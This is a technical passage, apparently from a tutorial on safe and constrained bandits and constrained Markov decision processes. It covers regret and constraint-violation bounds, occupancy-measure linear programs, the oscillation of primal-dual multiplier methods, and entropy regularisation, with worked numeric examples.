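OPLB is the version for linear problems, where each action has p known features and its mean reward and cost are unknown linear functions of them. One pull then provides information about other actions, so the learner can handle action sets that are infinite or change every round. Its regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/d) · p√T, up to logarithmic factors. Treating K separate arms as K features would give K√T, worse than OPB's √(KT). OPLB can also be impractical because the optimisation problem in each round is hard in general.

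### How much regret is unavoidable

In their 2024 version, Pacchiano and colleagues state the lower bound from the first section as

max( √((K − 1)T)/27, (1 − r₀)/(21d²) )

The first term comes from bandits without constraints. The second shows what a small margin costs a learner that must stay safe.

The proof of the second term uses two versions of a problem. In both, the baseline's cost is d below the threshold, and an arm with reward 1 has a cost 2d above it. Another arm has a reward three sevenths of the way from r₀ to 1. Its cost is 2d above the threshold in the first version and d below it in the second.

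In the high-cost version, the best policy plays the baseline two thirds of the time and the lucrative arm one third. In the low-cost version, the doubtful arm should replace the baseline, because it has the same cost and a higher reward. A learner with low regret in both versions must therefore play the baseline most of the time in the high-cost version and less than half the time in the low-cost one. It can only learn which version it is in by pulling the doubtful arm. The arm's two possible mean costs are 3d apart, so with noisy observations the learner needs on the order of 1/d² pulls. In the high-cost version, each of these pulls uses some of the cost allowance that the lucrative arm could have used, and loses 4(1 − r₀)/7 in reward. The total loss is therefore on the order of (1 − r₀)/d².

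With A as the baseline, the second term is 0.7, so the first dominates. At a margin of 0.01 the second term is 286. If the margin is as small as 1/√T, the second term grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round goes to zero. For a fixed margin and a long run, however, the lower bound is of order √(KT), without the upper bound's factor of (1 − r₀)/d, so it leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

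### When every action must be safe

If the limit applies to each action, the learner must never draw B, even as part of a mixture. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the problem is then unsolvable with K separate arms, because pulling A provides no information about B or C. The learner can make progress only if actions are related and it can move away from the baseline in small steps.

Suppose A and B are the ends of a scale of doses. A dose x between 0 and 1 has mean reward 0.4 + 0.4x and mean cost 0.1 + 0.5x, so the best safe dose is 0.4. At first the learner knows only that a full dose has a cost of at most 1, so its first dose can be at most 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This is the mixing rule with a dose in place of a probability. The learner estimates the slope of the cost from small doses, and as the estimate improves, it can verify that larger doses are safe.

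Learning is slower than with mixing because a small dose gives less information per round. A mixture that plays B with probability x gives a full observation of B in a fraction x of rounds. A dose x multiplies the drug's effect by x but leaves the noise unchanged, so each round provides only x² of the information in a full observation. The learner needs about 4,000 rounds to bring the pessimistic cost of a full dose down to 0.9, compared with about 900 for mixing.

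*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a harder version, in which the learner observes only a noisy loss and never the cost. The loss and the constraint depend on the same unknown parameters. The algorithm starts with random actions from a small region that is safe for all plausible parameters. It then repeatedly computes which actions are safe for every parameter value still consistent with the data, and picks the most promising of these.

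The regret depends on how far the best action lies below the constraint's limit. If this slack is positive and known, an exploration phase of logarithmic length is enough to verify that the best action is safe, and total regret is of order √T. If the slack is zero or unknown, the guarantee worsens to T^(2/3), or 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. After T′ rounds of exploration, the learner still has to stay about 1/√T′ away from the boundary, which adds about T/√T′ to the total regret. Exploration adds about T′, and the sum is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3).

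The √T case is of limited use because, when the reward is linear and the set of actions is convex, a best action with slack would also be best without the constraint. The guarantee is therefore worse whenever the constraint changes the best action. Amani and colleagues also propose a heuristic that estimates the slack during exploration to decide when to stop exploring. In their simulations, it reduced regret when the slack was positive.

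When the learner observes costs, the 2024 algorithms of Pacchiano and colleagues achieve regret of order √T even if the limit binds, provided the learner can scale every action back towards the baseline. They again use a wider reward interval. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids the fixed factor α. Its algorithm, ROFUL, first picks the action that would be best if both its reward and its cost were as favourable as the data allow. It then scales that action back until its cost would be within the threshold even in the worst case the data allow. With several drugs, for example, the first step chooses the combination and the second sets the dose. The baseline is a dose of zero at zero cost, so the threshold equals the margin d, and regret is of order p√T/d.

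The widened interval depends on worst-case constants that the designer fixes in advance, while ROFUL's scaling improves with the data. In simulations with ten random directions, Hutchinson and colleagues found that ROFUL had lower average regret than the widened interval when thresholds were between 0.25 and 1. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, the two had similar average regret, and the widened interval gave more consistent results.

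ROFUL also rarely picks a wrong direction if the best one is clearly better. If every safe action in another direction earns at least Δ less than the best action, the number of rounds in which ROFUL picks a wrong direction grows only like p² log² T / (d²Δ²). If Δ is known, a learner can identify the right direction, restart, and learn only how far to go in it. Its regret is then of order p²/(d²Δ) + √T/d, so the number of features no longer multiplies √T.

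The remaining √T comes from uncertainty about the safety boundary. After t rounds, the learner can estimate the largest safe dose only to within about 1/√t. To avoid ever exceeding the limit, it has to stay about that far below it in each round, and these shortfalls add up to order √T.

### Doing without a baseline

A learner that is allowed to exceed the threshold occasionally does not need a baseline. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proposes a doubly optimistic learner, which is optimistic about safety as well as reward. It pulls every arm once. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest plausible reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is at most the threshold.

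Chen and colleagues have clinical trials in mind, where costs cannot be pooled across patients, so they apply the limit to each arm. This makes C the benchmark in the running example. In each round, they penalize the learner by the larger of the reward shortfall and the excess cost. The penalty is 0.1 for arm A, from the reward gap, and 0.3 for arm B, from the cost gap.

Both gaps limit how often the learner makes mistakes. B has the highest reward, so the learner favours it until its lowest plausible cost rises above 0.3. With the usual radius and 10,000 rounds, this takes at most about 820 pulls and adds at most 246 in excess cost. The basic primal-dual learner accumulates a strong violation of about 1,200 over the same number of rounds. The doubly optimistic learner stops pulling A once it is confident that A earns less than C. If an arm is both unsafe and inferior, the learner stops pulling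 it once it is confident of either.

In general, the number of pulls of an inferior or unsafe arm grows like ln T divided by the square of its larger gap. Chen and colleagues prove a sharper version using confidence intervals suited to rewards and costs between 0 and 1. In the example, the leading term is about 48 pulls of B and 457 of A, although the remaining terms can be larger in such a short run. They also prove a lower bound that matches the regret bound as T goes to infinity. In their simulations, variants based on Thompson sampling tended to do better on average.

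The logarithmic bound is useful only if the gaps are not too small, meaning that every other arm either earns clearly less than the best arm or costs clearly more than the threshold. If B cost 0.31, the learner might not rule it out in 10,000 rounds, though each pull would exceed the threshold by only 0.01. For arbitrary gaps, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of order √(KT log T). The best arm, C, needs no margin below the threshold. It costs exactly 0.3, so its lowest plausible cost stays at or below the threshold and the learner keeps it as a candidate, whereas a pessimistic learner could never verify that C is safe.

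Despite its logarithmic regret, this learner can earn less than OPB. Once it settles on C, it earns 0.06 less per round than the 60/40 mixture, or 600 less over 10,000 rounds, whereas OPB loses 350 to pessimism in the idealised run with known rewards. The doubly optimistic learner also makes most of its violations early, when it pulls B outright at twice the threshold, so it is unsuitable where a single large violation would be unacceptable.

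### Trading regret for violation

With a continuous range of actions, logarithmic bounds on both regret and violation are no longer possible. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) prove in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* that for every method there is a problem on which strong regret or strong violation is at least of order √T. This holds even when every alternative to the best action is clearly worse or clearly unsafe, so that regret would be logarithmic if the constraints were known.

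In the dose example, the best dose is 0.4, but after t rounds the learner knows it only to within about 1/√t. A dose that is too low loses reward, and one that is too high exceeds the threshold. In either case the error shrinks like 1/√t and adds up to order √T over the run. A learner with separate arms avoids this because it only has to identify C from a finite list.

But the learner can choose which of the two errors to make. A pessimistic learner errs towards low doses, so it never violates the constraint, and its regret is of order √T. Chen and colleagues' doubly optimistic algorithm, DOSLB, errs towards high doses, so its strong regret is of order log² T and its strong violation is of order √T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues found the same trade-off between regret and violation rates for minimum-revenue constraints.

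DOSLB's logarithmic rate again depends on gaps. The best action must be unique, and it lies at a corner where certain constraints hold with equality. Any other set of constraints the learner might mistake for these must lead to a clearly inferior or clearly unsafe action. The learner then settles on the right constraints after a few mistakes, and the remaining violations come from small errors in its estimates of them. *Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) extends the approach to a class of nonlinear problems, with logarithmic regret and violation that grows at a rate between log T and √T.

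If the designer ignores any excess below a fixed tolerance ε, both strong regret and the remaining violation are of order log² T. An excess that shrinks like 1/√t falls below ε after about 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 rounds when ε is 0.01. Chen and colleagues argue that such a tolerance is often reasonable. In a drug trial, slightly exceeding a limit on side effects affects a patient almost the same way as meeting it exactly. The limit also applies only to the mean, so some patients have harmful side effects even at a permitted dose. A pessimistic learner would gain little from the same tolerance, because it must stay near the baseline for a long time and its regret remains of order √T.

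## Extending the method from single decisions to episodes

So far the learner has made one decision per round, with no effect on later rounds. A doctor who treats a patient over several visits has a harder problem, because a drug given at one visit changes the patient's condition at the next. Any limit on side effects probably applies to the whole course of treatment.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) from the first section covers such cases, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Taking action a in state s at step h yields a mean reward r_h(s, a) and a mean cost c_h(s, a), both between 0 and 1, and leads to state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). A policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability π_h(a | s), and its expected total cost over an episode may not exceed τ.

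### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that it visits state s and takes action a at step h. The expected reward at step h is each pair's mean reward times its probability, summed over pairs. Adding up the steps gives the expected reward of an episode:

Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a).

The expected cost has the same form, with c in place of r. The expected reward and expected cost are therefore both linear in q, as they were in the arm probabilities of a bandit.

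The entries of q cannot be negative, and they must satisfy flow conditions. If μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, these are

Σ_a q_1(s, a) = μ(s), and

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′) for h > 1.

In other words, the probability of acting in a state equals the probability of arriving there. Conversely, any q that satisfies these conditions belongs to a policy, which Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, recover by the formula

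π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b).

If the policy never reaches s at step h, the formula gives 0/0 and any action will do.

The episodic problem, maximising the expected reward subject to the flow conditions and the cost limit, is therefore a linear program with SAH variables. The argument that limited a bandit's mixture to m + 1 arms also applies here, so with m cost constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most m state-step pairs and takes a fixed action in all others.

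### A two-step example

Suppose an episode has two steps, and the actions are A and B from the running example. After the first step, the episode moves either to state x, where B earns more than usual, or to state y, where B earns less.

| Step and state | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, start | A | 0.4 | 0.1 | x or y, with probability 1/2 each |
| 1, start | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | y |
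| 2, x | A | 0.4 | 0.1 | end |
| 2, x | B | 0.9 | 0.6 | end |
| 2, y | A | 0.4 | 0.1 | end |
| 2, y | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | end |

The threshold is 0.6 for the episode, or 0.3 per step as before. Let p be the probability of taking B at the start, u the probability of reaching x and taking B there, and w the same for y. These are three of the six entries of the occupancy measure, and the flow conditions determine the other three. Compared with taking A throughout, B always adds 0.5 to the cost, so

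reward = 0.8 + 0.4p + 0.5u + 0.2w

cost = 0.2 + 0.5(p + u + w).

The cost limit requires p + u + w ≤ 0.8. Also, u can be at most (1 − p)/2, the probability that the learner reaches x.

B is worth most in x, but the learner can reach x only by taking A first. If it always takes A first, then p = 0 and u = 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 goes to w, for a reward of 1.11. Raising p by 0.1 lowers u and w by 0.05 each, which adds 0.04 to the reward and subtracts 0.035. The reward therefore rises until w reaches zero, at p = 0.6 and u = 0.2. After that, any increase in p lowers u by the same amount and reduces the reward. So the best policy takes B with probability 0.6 at the start, always takes B in x and always takes A in y. Its reward is 1.14 and its cost is exactly 0.6.

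The multiplier has to account for both steps. At the first step, B earns 0.4 more reward than A and incurs 0.5 more cost, a ratio of 0.8. But B also gives up a 50% chance of reaching x, where the policy would earn 0.5 more reward and incur 0.5 more cost than in y. This lowers B's extra reward and extra cost by 0.25 each, to 0.15 and 0.25, so the multiplier is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. A learner that used only the first step would set the multiplier too high, at 0.8.

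### Strong duality without concavity

The expected reward of an episode isn't a concave function of the action probabilities. For example, suppose two policies both choose A in y. The first chooses A at the start and B in x, and earns 1.05. The second chooses B at the start and would choose A in x, which it never reaches, and earns 1.2. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2, both at the start and in x. This policy earns 1.0625, but if the expected reward were concave, it would earn at least 1.125, the average of the two rewards.

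The learner can still earn 1.125 by tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two policies. The occupancy measure of this mixture is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. The recovery formula gives a single policy with the same occupancy measure. That policy takes B half the time at the start and always takes B in x, because the only one of the two original policies that reaches x takes B there. Any mixture of policies has the same occupancy measure as some single policy, so the set of occupancy measures is convex.

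The proof of strong duality in the first section relied on the same kind of coin toss, so it applies to episodes unchanged. Efroni and colleagues remark that the objective in reinforcement learning is linear in the occupancy measure, although people often call it non-convex. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same linear program to prove duality for problems with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less.

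We can check the result in the example. At a price of 0.6, the best action in x is B, which scores 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54, and the best action in y is A, which scores 0.34. At the start, A scores 0.34 + (0.54 + 0.34)/2 = 0.78 and B scores 0.44 + 0.34 = 0.78. Adding the credit of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.78 gives 1.14, the constrained optimum.

Strong duality can fail if the learner is not allowed to randomise. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set. In the paper's example, the best permitted deterministic policy earns 1.05, but the smallest value of the dual function is 1.14. A similar duality gap can appear when the policy is a neural network that can represent only some policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* shows that the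 size of this gap depends on how well the network can represent policies.

### Too many policies to treat as arms

In principle, a CMDP is a bandit in which each deterministic policy is an arm, and mixing the arms is enough to reach the optimum. In the example, the learner can take B and then A in 60% of episodes. In the other 40%, it can take A first, then B in state x or A in state y.

Treating each policy as an arm is difficult because there are so many policies. A deterministic policy chooses one of A actions for each of the SH combinations of state and step, so there are A^(SH) policies. With five states, two actions and three steps, there are 2^15 = 32,768 policies, but the occupancy measure has only 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 entries. With six steps, there are about a billion policies and 60 entries.

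A bandit algorithm would need 32,768 episodes just to try each policy once. It would also waste most of its data, because taking B in some state at some step gives information about every policy that does the same, which is half of them. A learner that estimates rewards, costs and transitions separately for each state, action and step can use every observation to evaluate all of those policies.

### Estimating the transitions

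In a bandit, the learner knows which distributions over arms it can choose and has to learn only their rewards and costs. In a CMDP, the learner also has to estimate the set of possible occupancy measures, because the flow conditions depend on unknown transition probabilities.

An error in the estimated transition probabilities can cause a violation even if every reward and cost is known exactly. Suppose the learner estimates that A leads to x with probability 0.4, when the true probability is 0.5. Under this estimate, the best policy takes B with probability 0.67 at the start, B in x and A in y. Its estimated cost is 0.6, but it reaches x more often than estimated, so its true cost is 0.617.

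### The failure of Bellman's principle

In an unconstrained decision process, some policy is optimal from every state at every step. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it allows backward induction. The learner finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses the values of those actions to find the best action at the step before, and so on.

A cost constraint breaks the principle. In the example, the optimal policy takes A in y and earns 0.4 there. B would earn 0.6 at a cost of 0.6, which would be allowed even if the whole episode's threshold applied from y onwards. The policy takes A because the same cost yields more reward elsewhere. Backward induction can't account for this, since it has to choose an action in y before it reaches the start.

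The failure also makes learning harder to analyse. Suppose the learner has taken an action n times in some state. Its error in predicting future reward is then

Σ_{s′} (p̂(s′) − p(s′)) V(s′),

where p̂ is the estimated transition probability and V(s′) is the reward it expects from s′ onwards, which is at most H. If V were fixed in advance, most of the errors would cancel and the sum would be about H/√n. But the learner computes V from the same data as p̂, so V may be high exactly where p̂ is too high. In the worst case nothing cancels, and the sum is about H√(S/n).

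For unconstrained problems, a technique from 2017 avoids the extra factor √S. It splits V into the values of the optimal policy, which do not depend on the data, and a remainder that shrinks as the learner improves. Bounding the remainder requires the optimal policy to be at least as good as the learner's in every state. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) shows that this step fails under constraints, because the optimal policy is guaranteed to be best only from the initial state. In state y, for instance, a policy that takes B beats the optimal policy by 0.2.

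These algorithms instead use a bound that holds for all possible value functions V at once. A grid with spacing ε contains about (H/ε)^S such functions, and a confidence interval that covers all of them is wider than one for a single fixed V by a factor of about √S. The algorithms' regret and violation over K episodes are of order H^2.5 · S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors. With S = 100 states, the extra factor is 10, so the learner needs about 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret.

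### Four algorithms for an unknown CMDP

In the same year, Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms that remain a useful starting point. The algorithms minimise a main cost c instead of maximising reward, under I constraints with costs d_i and thresholds α_i. K is the number of episodes, and 𝒩 is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. All four use optimistic estimates, lowering each estimated cost by a confidence radius.

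OptCMDP keeps a confidence interval for every transition probability. Before each episode, it chooses a policy and a plausible transition model together, so as to minimise the optimistic main cost under the optimistic constraints. This problem is not linear in q, because it multiplies unknown transitions by unknown occupancies. The algorithm therefore works with the products themselves,

z_h(s, a, s′) = p_h(s′ | s, a) q_h(s, a),

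which are the probabilities of visiting s, taking a and moving to s′. If p̄ is the estimated transition probability and β its radius, the confidence interval becomes a pair of linear constraints:

(p̄ − β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y) ≤ z_h(s, a, s′) ≤ (p̄ + β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y).

The result is an extended linear program with about S²AH variables. Dividing z by the appropriate sums recovers both the policy and the transition model.

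Kalagarla and colleagues use almost the same program, but their learner keeps each policy until it has collected enough new data on some state and action, typically as much as it had before. The number of programs it must solve therefore grows only logarithmically as the required accuracy increases. They prove that, when costs are known and transitions are the same at every step, the learner plays a policy more than ε from optimal, or more than ε over a threshold, in at most order SA𝒩²H²/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

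OptCMDP-bonus uses the estimated transitions as if they were correct. To stay optimistic, it lowers each cost further, by a bonus of H times the sum of the transition radii. It then needs to solve only an ordinary linear program with SAH variables. But large bonuses can push the estimated cost of an episode far below zero. The learner could cut these values off at zero in backward induction, but Efroni and colleagues did not find a way to do this in the linear program.

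As a result, the term in the regret bound that doesn't depend on K is much larger. It is of order S²H⁴A(𝒩H + S), compared with (√𝒩 + H)H²SA for OptCMDP. With five states, two actions, three steps and 𝒩 = 5, the two terms are 81,000 and about 470, ignoring constants and logarithms.

OptDual-CMDP replaces the constraints with multipliers λ_i. Before each episode, it finds the policy and plausible transition model with the lowest optimistic value of c + Σ_i λ_i d_i. This problem has no constraint, so backward induction solves it. At each step, the algorithm also shifts probability towards the cheapest next states, as far as the confidence intervals allow. It then updates each multiplier by

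λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + (estimated constraint cost − α_i)/t_λ).

The estimate is the optimistic cost of the whole episode under the chosen policy and model. A larger t_λ means smaller steps.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP does not search for the best policy at all. It evaluates the current policy under the estimated transitions and the bonus-adjusted costs, cutting negative values off at zero. This gives the expected remaining cost Q_h(s, a) of each action, with constraint costs weighted by their multipliers. It then shifts each action's probability according to

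new π_h(a | s) ∝ old π_h(a | s) · exp(−t_K Q_h(s, a)),

where t_K is another step size. The multiplier update is the same as in OptDual-CMDP, except that it also has an upper limit.

### The bounds, and the meaning of ρ

The paper uses the letter ρ for a different quantity from the Slater margin. To avoid confusion, we write it as ρ_E. For a policy π̄ that satisfies every constraint with room to spare,

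ρ_E = (main cost of π̄ − optimal main cost) / (smallest gap between π̄ and a threshold).

This is the bound on the multipliers from the first section. In the two-step example, the Slater margin is 0.4, and a policy that always takes A has ρ_E = (1.14 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.85.

| Algorithm | Work before each episode | Regret | Violation | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | linear program, about S²AH variables | √(S𝒩H⁴K) | √(S𝒩H⁴K) | strong |
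| OptCMDP-bonus | linear program, SAH variables | √(S𝒩H⁴K) | √(S𝒩H⁴K) | strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | backward induction over actions and plausible transitions | √(S𝒩H⁴K) + ρ_E√(H²IK) | (1 + 1/ρ_E)√(IS𝒩H⁴K) | weak |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | evaluation of one policy for I + 1 costs | √(S𝒩H⁴K) + (1 + Iρ_E)√(H⁴K) | (1 + 1/ρ_E)√(IS𝒩H⁴K) + I√(H⁴K) | weak |

The table omits logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. It gives the bounds as the paper states them, but they seem to be missing a factor of √A. The lemmas used to prove them give √(S𝒩AH⁴K), which is about 64,000 for the small problem above over a million episodes. When every state can follow every other, 𝒩 equals S, and the bounds contain the same extra √S as those of Brantley and colleagues.

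The factor 1/ρ_E in the violation bounds looks odd because it makes them worse when the optimal multipliers are small. It appears because the proof weights violation by ρ_E and divides by that weight at the end. A designer can avoid it by using a larger ρ_E, since any upper bound on the multipliers will do. A larger value is also safer because the violation proof requires ρ_E to be at least twice the sum of the optimal multipliers, while the definition only guarantees that it is at least the sum. Doubling ρ_E fixes this and changes only the constants. In both multiplier methods, the designer has to supply ρ_E in advance.

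### Why only the linear programs have strong guarantees

The linear programs have strong guarantees by the same argument as the optimistic linear program for bandits. Each chosen policy satisfies the constraint under the optimistic estimates, so its true cost can exceed α_i by at most the gap between its true and optimistic costs. This gap is never negative, so the sum of the gaps bounds the total violation even when episodes with costs below α_i cannot offset those above it. The sum is of order √K because the learner collects data in exactly the states its policy visits.

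In the multiplier methods, an individual policy can violate even the optimistic constraint because the multiplier, as with the basic learner, limits only the signed sum of the excess costs. The proofs for both methods average the occupancy measures of all the policies played and show that a single policy with this average would be nearly optimal and nearly safe, but the learner may never play that policy.

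In the two-step example, a multiplier learner that knows the model and uses backward induction almost always plays a deterministic policy. Once its multiplier is close to 0.6, it switches between two of them:

| Policy | Share of episodes | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at the start, then A | 60% | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| A at the start, then B in x or A in y | 40% | 1.05 | 0.45 |

The averages are 1.14 and 0.6, so weak regret and weak violation stay close to zero. But the cost exceeds the threshold by 0.1 in 600 of every 1,000 episodes, which adds up to a strong violation of 60. The linear program instead returns the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, which randomises at the start of each episode and has an expected cost of 0.6 in every episode.

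Efroni and colleagues believe the weaker guarantees come from the methods themselves, not just their proofs, because the underlying results on dual gradient descent concern averages. Later primal-dual algorithms, such as the one in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), change the updates to obtain strong bounds. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) adds pessimism to both approaches. Its linear program avoids any violation with high probability, while its primal-dual version tightens the threshold and violates the constraint only in early episodes.

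### Removing the extra state factor

Fixing the multiplier also makes backward induction work again, despite the failure of Bellman's principle in the constrained problem. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) use this in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* to remove the factor √S. In backward induction, the values from step h + 1 onwards depend only on the transition estimates for later steps, not on the estimate for step h. This restores most of the cancellation that was lost when V and p̂ came from the same data.

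The dual variable still depends on all the data, so the algorithm rounds it to a finite grid. The confidence bounds then have to cover only a limited number of values. The algorithm also updates the transition estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits the number of possible data sets the proof has to cover.

With suitable settings, regret and violation are both of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for problems without constraints. The result applies to weak regret and weak violation, with one constraint and known rewards and costs.

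If the final policy may exceed the threshold by ε, the learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best reward. For five states, two actions, three steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 27,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number does not depend on the Slater margin because the algorithm loosens the threshold by ε/2, which guarantees some margin. If the final policy may not exceed the threshold at all, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²), where ρ is again the Slater margin. For a margin of 0.4, this is about 1.5 million episodes. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it can sample any state and action at will.

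This efficiency takes more computation. Before each episode, the algorithm runs many primal-dual updates on its estimated model and then plays the average of the resulting policies. When small violations are allowed, the theorem requires about H⁴/ε⁴ updates, each with its own backward induction. In the small problem above, that is about 810,000 updates per episode, compared with one for OptDual-CMDP.

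## Detecting and stopping oscillation

Multiplier methods have only weak guarantees because the current policy can keep oscillating between unsafe and over-cautious behavior, even when the average of all policies is close to optimal.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The basic learner alternates between A and B. A learner that changes its probabilities gradually also oscillates instead of settling on the 60/40 mixture. Suppose it is given the averages and uses only A and B. After each round, it multiplies each arm's probability by exp(η(r(a) − λc(a))) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It also adds η times the policy's excess cost to the multiplier λ. With a step size η of 0.1, it soon repeats a cycle of about 280 rounds.

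| Multiplier | Value | Probability of B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| at its lowest | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| rising | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| at its highest | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| falling | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the multiplier is at its correct value, but the policy still reflects the earlier rounds, when the multiplier penalized B too little. The policy therefore still violates the constraint, and the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the policy returns to the right mixture, the multiplier is twice its correct value, so the policy overshoots and chooses B too rarely.

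To see why the swings don't die out, we can measure the learner's distance from the optimum by

Φ = Σ_a π*(a) ln(π*(a)/π(a)) + (λ* − λ)²/2.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the policy equals π*. If B has probability p, one update changes this term by about 0.5η(p − 0.4)(0.8 − λ) and changes the second term by the same amount with the opposite sign. So for small steps Φ stays constant and the learner circles the optimum. Larger steps push the learner slowly outwards until the multiplier hits zero.

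The averages are still correct. The multiplier returns to its starting value only if the excess costs over the cycle sum to about zero, so the average cost equals the threshold. But strong violation keeps growing. Each unit of excess raises the multiplier by 0.1, and the multiplier rises by 1.6 while the policy is unsafe, so each cycle adds 16 to the strong violation, for a total of about 570 over 10,000 rounds. Reducing the step size to 0.01 makes each cycle ten times as long and its excess ten times as large, so the violation per round does not change.

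### What to log

The running mean of cost does not show the oscillation. After 10,000 rounds it is within 0.002 of the threshold, while the current policy's expected cost is still moving between 0.15 and 0.49. Plotting each policy's expected cost, Σ_a π_t(a)c(a), against t does show it. These values are best computed after the run with the final cost estimates, because the optimistic estimates used during the run are too low. In an episodic problem, one can save a policy every few episodes and evaluate it either in the estimated model or by running it unchanged for many episodes.

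A moving average of observed costs also reveals oscillation if its window is much shorter than a cycle. When costs are 0 or 1, a window of 50 rounds has a standard error of about 0.065, which is small enough to show swings of 0.15 or more. A window of 280 rounds would average out those swings.

Averaging over repeated runs is also misleading, because the runs oscillate out of phase and their oscillations partly cancel. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* therefore plots single runs and compares fluctuations within each run across 30 random seeds.

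### Experiments with unregularised methods

Müller and colleagues tested whether the oscillation matters in practice. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and did not give the learner the transition probabilities. They drew the rewards at random and gave each action a cost close to its reward, plus noise, because a constraint unrelated to the reward is usually easy to satisfy and causes no oscillation.

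The experiments compared the primal-dual and dual algorithms of Efroni and colleagues with versions that add the regularisation described below, all over 4,000 episodes. Each algorithm was run five times at each of six parameter settings, and the reported results are for its best setting.

The unregularised policies repeatedly violated the constraint until the end of the run, while the oscillations of the regularised ones died down. The unregularised algorithms looked better by the weak sums, but the regularised ones were better by the strong sums for both reward and cost. Changing the step size changed how fast the unregularised methods oscillated but not how far, as in the two-arm example.

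Müller and colleagues conclude that the strong regret of the unregularised methods grows linearly. The evidence is that the swings in individual policies do not shrink. The cumulative curves alone are not enough to show this, since they can look sublinear over 4,000 episodes. Lu and colleagues found persistent oscillation in a constrained bandit with only two arms, so oscillation doesn't require multi-step episodes or unknown transitions.

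### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian. Let ν be a small positive number. The regularised Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) + ν(−Σ_a π(a) ln π(a) + λ²/2).

The sum with its minus sign is the policy's entropy, which is largest when all arms are equally likely. The policy maximises the whole expression and the multiplier minimises it, so the entropy term discourages extreme policies and the squared term discourages large multipliers. For a bandit, the updates become

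new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ην) · exp(η(r(a) − λc(a)))

new λ = (1 − ην)λ + η(c(π) − τ), kept between 0 and Λ.

Both updates multiply the effect of earlier rounds by 1 − ην, so old excess cost no longer keeps the price λ high indefinitely. In episodic problems, the learner replaces r(a) − λc(a) with the expected remaining reward minus λ times the expected remaining cost, including entropy from later steps. It estimates all of these quantities optimistically.

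The regularised problem has a unique solution. If we measure Φ from that solution, then with a known model

Φ after t updates ≤ (1 − ην)^t · Φ at the start + a term of order η/ν.

In the two-arm example with η = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, swings around the solution shrink to about a fifth of their size in 1,000 rounds. Finite steps push the learner away from the solution. With ν = 0.002 and the same step size, this push is stronger than the damping, so the learner never settles.

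Damping also moves the solution, because the multiplier stops changing only when the excess cost equals νλ. For ν = 0.02, the learner settles on choosing B with probability 0.43, at a cost of 0.316, so it exceeds the threshold by 0.016 in every round. A smaller ν reduces this excess but needs smaller steps and more time.

The first strong bound comes from balancing these errors. For episodes of H steps and Slater margin ρ, Müller and colleagues bound the excess cost in an episode by roughly

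√(2H³Φ) + νΛ + H²/(ρΛ).

The last term arises because their proof bounds several constraints separately by making the cap Λ much larger than the optimal multipliers. Over T episodes, they set ν to T^(−1/7) and let Λ grow like T^(1/14), so the last two terms are each of order T^(−1/14). Summing over the episodes gives strong regret and violation of order T^(13/14), or about T^0.93. The current policy also converges, not only the average.

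This bound is sublinear but very weak. Ignoring constants, it guarantees an average error per episode below 0.1 only after 10^14 episodes. For 4,000 episodes of five steps, the theorem requires ν = 0.31 and a step size of about 0.0001 times the Slater margin, but in their experiments Müller and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.02 for ν and step sizes from 0.05 to 0.2.

### Covering the remaining error with a margin

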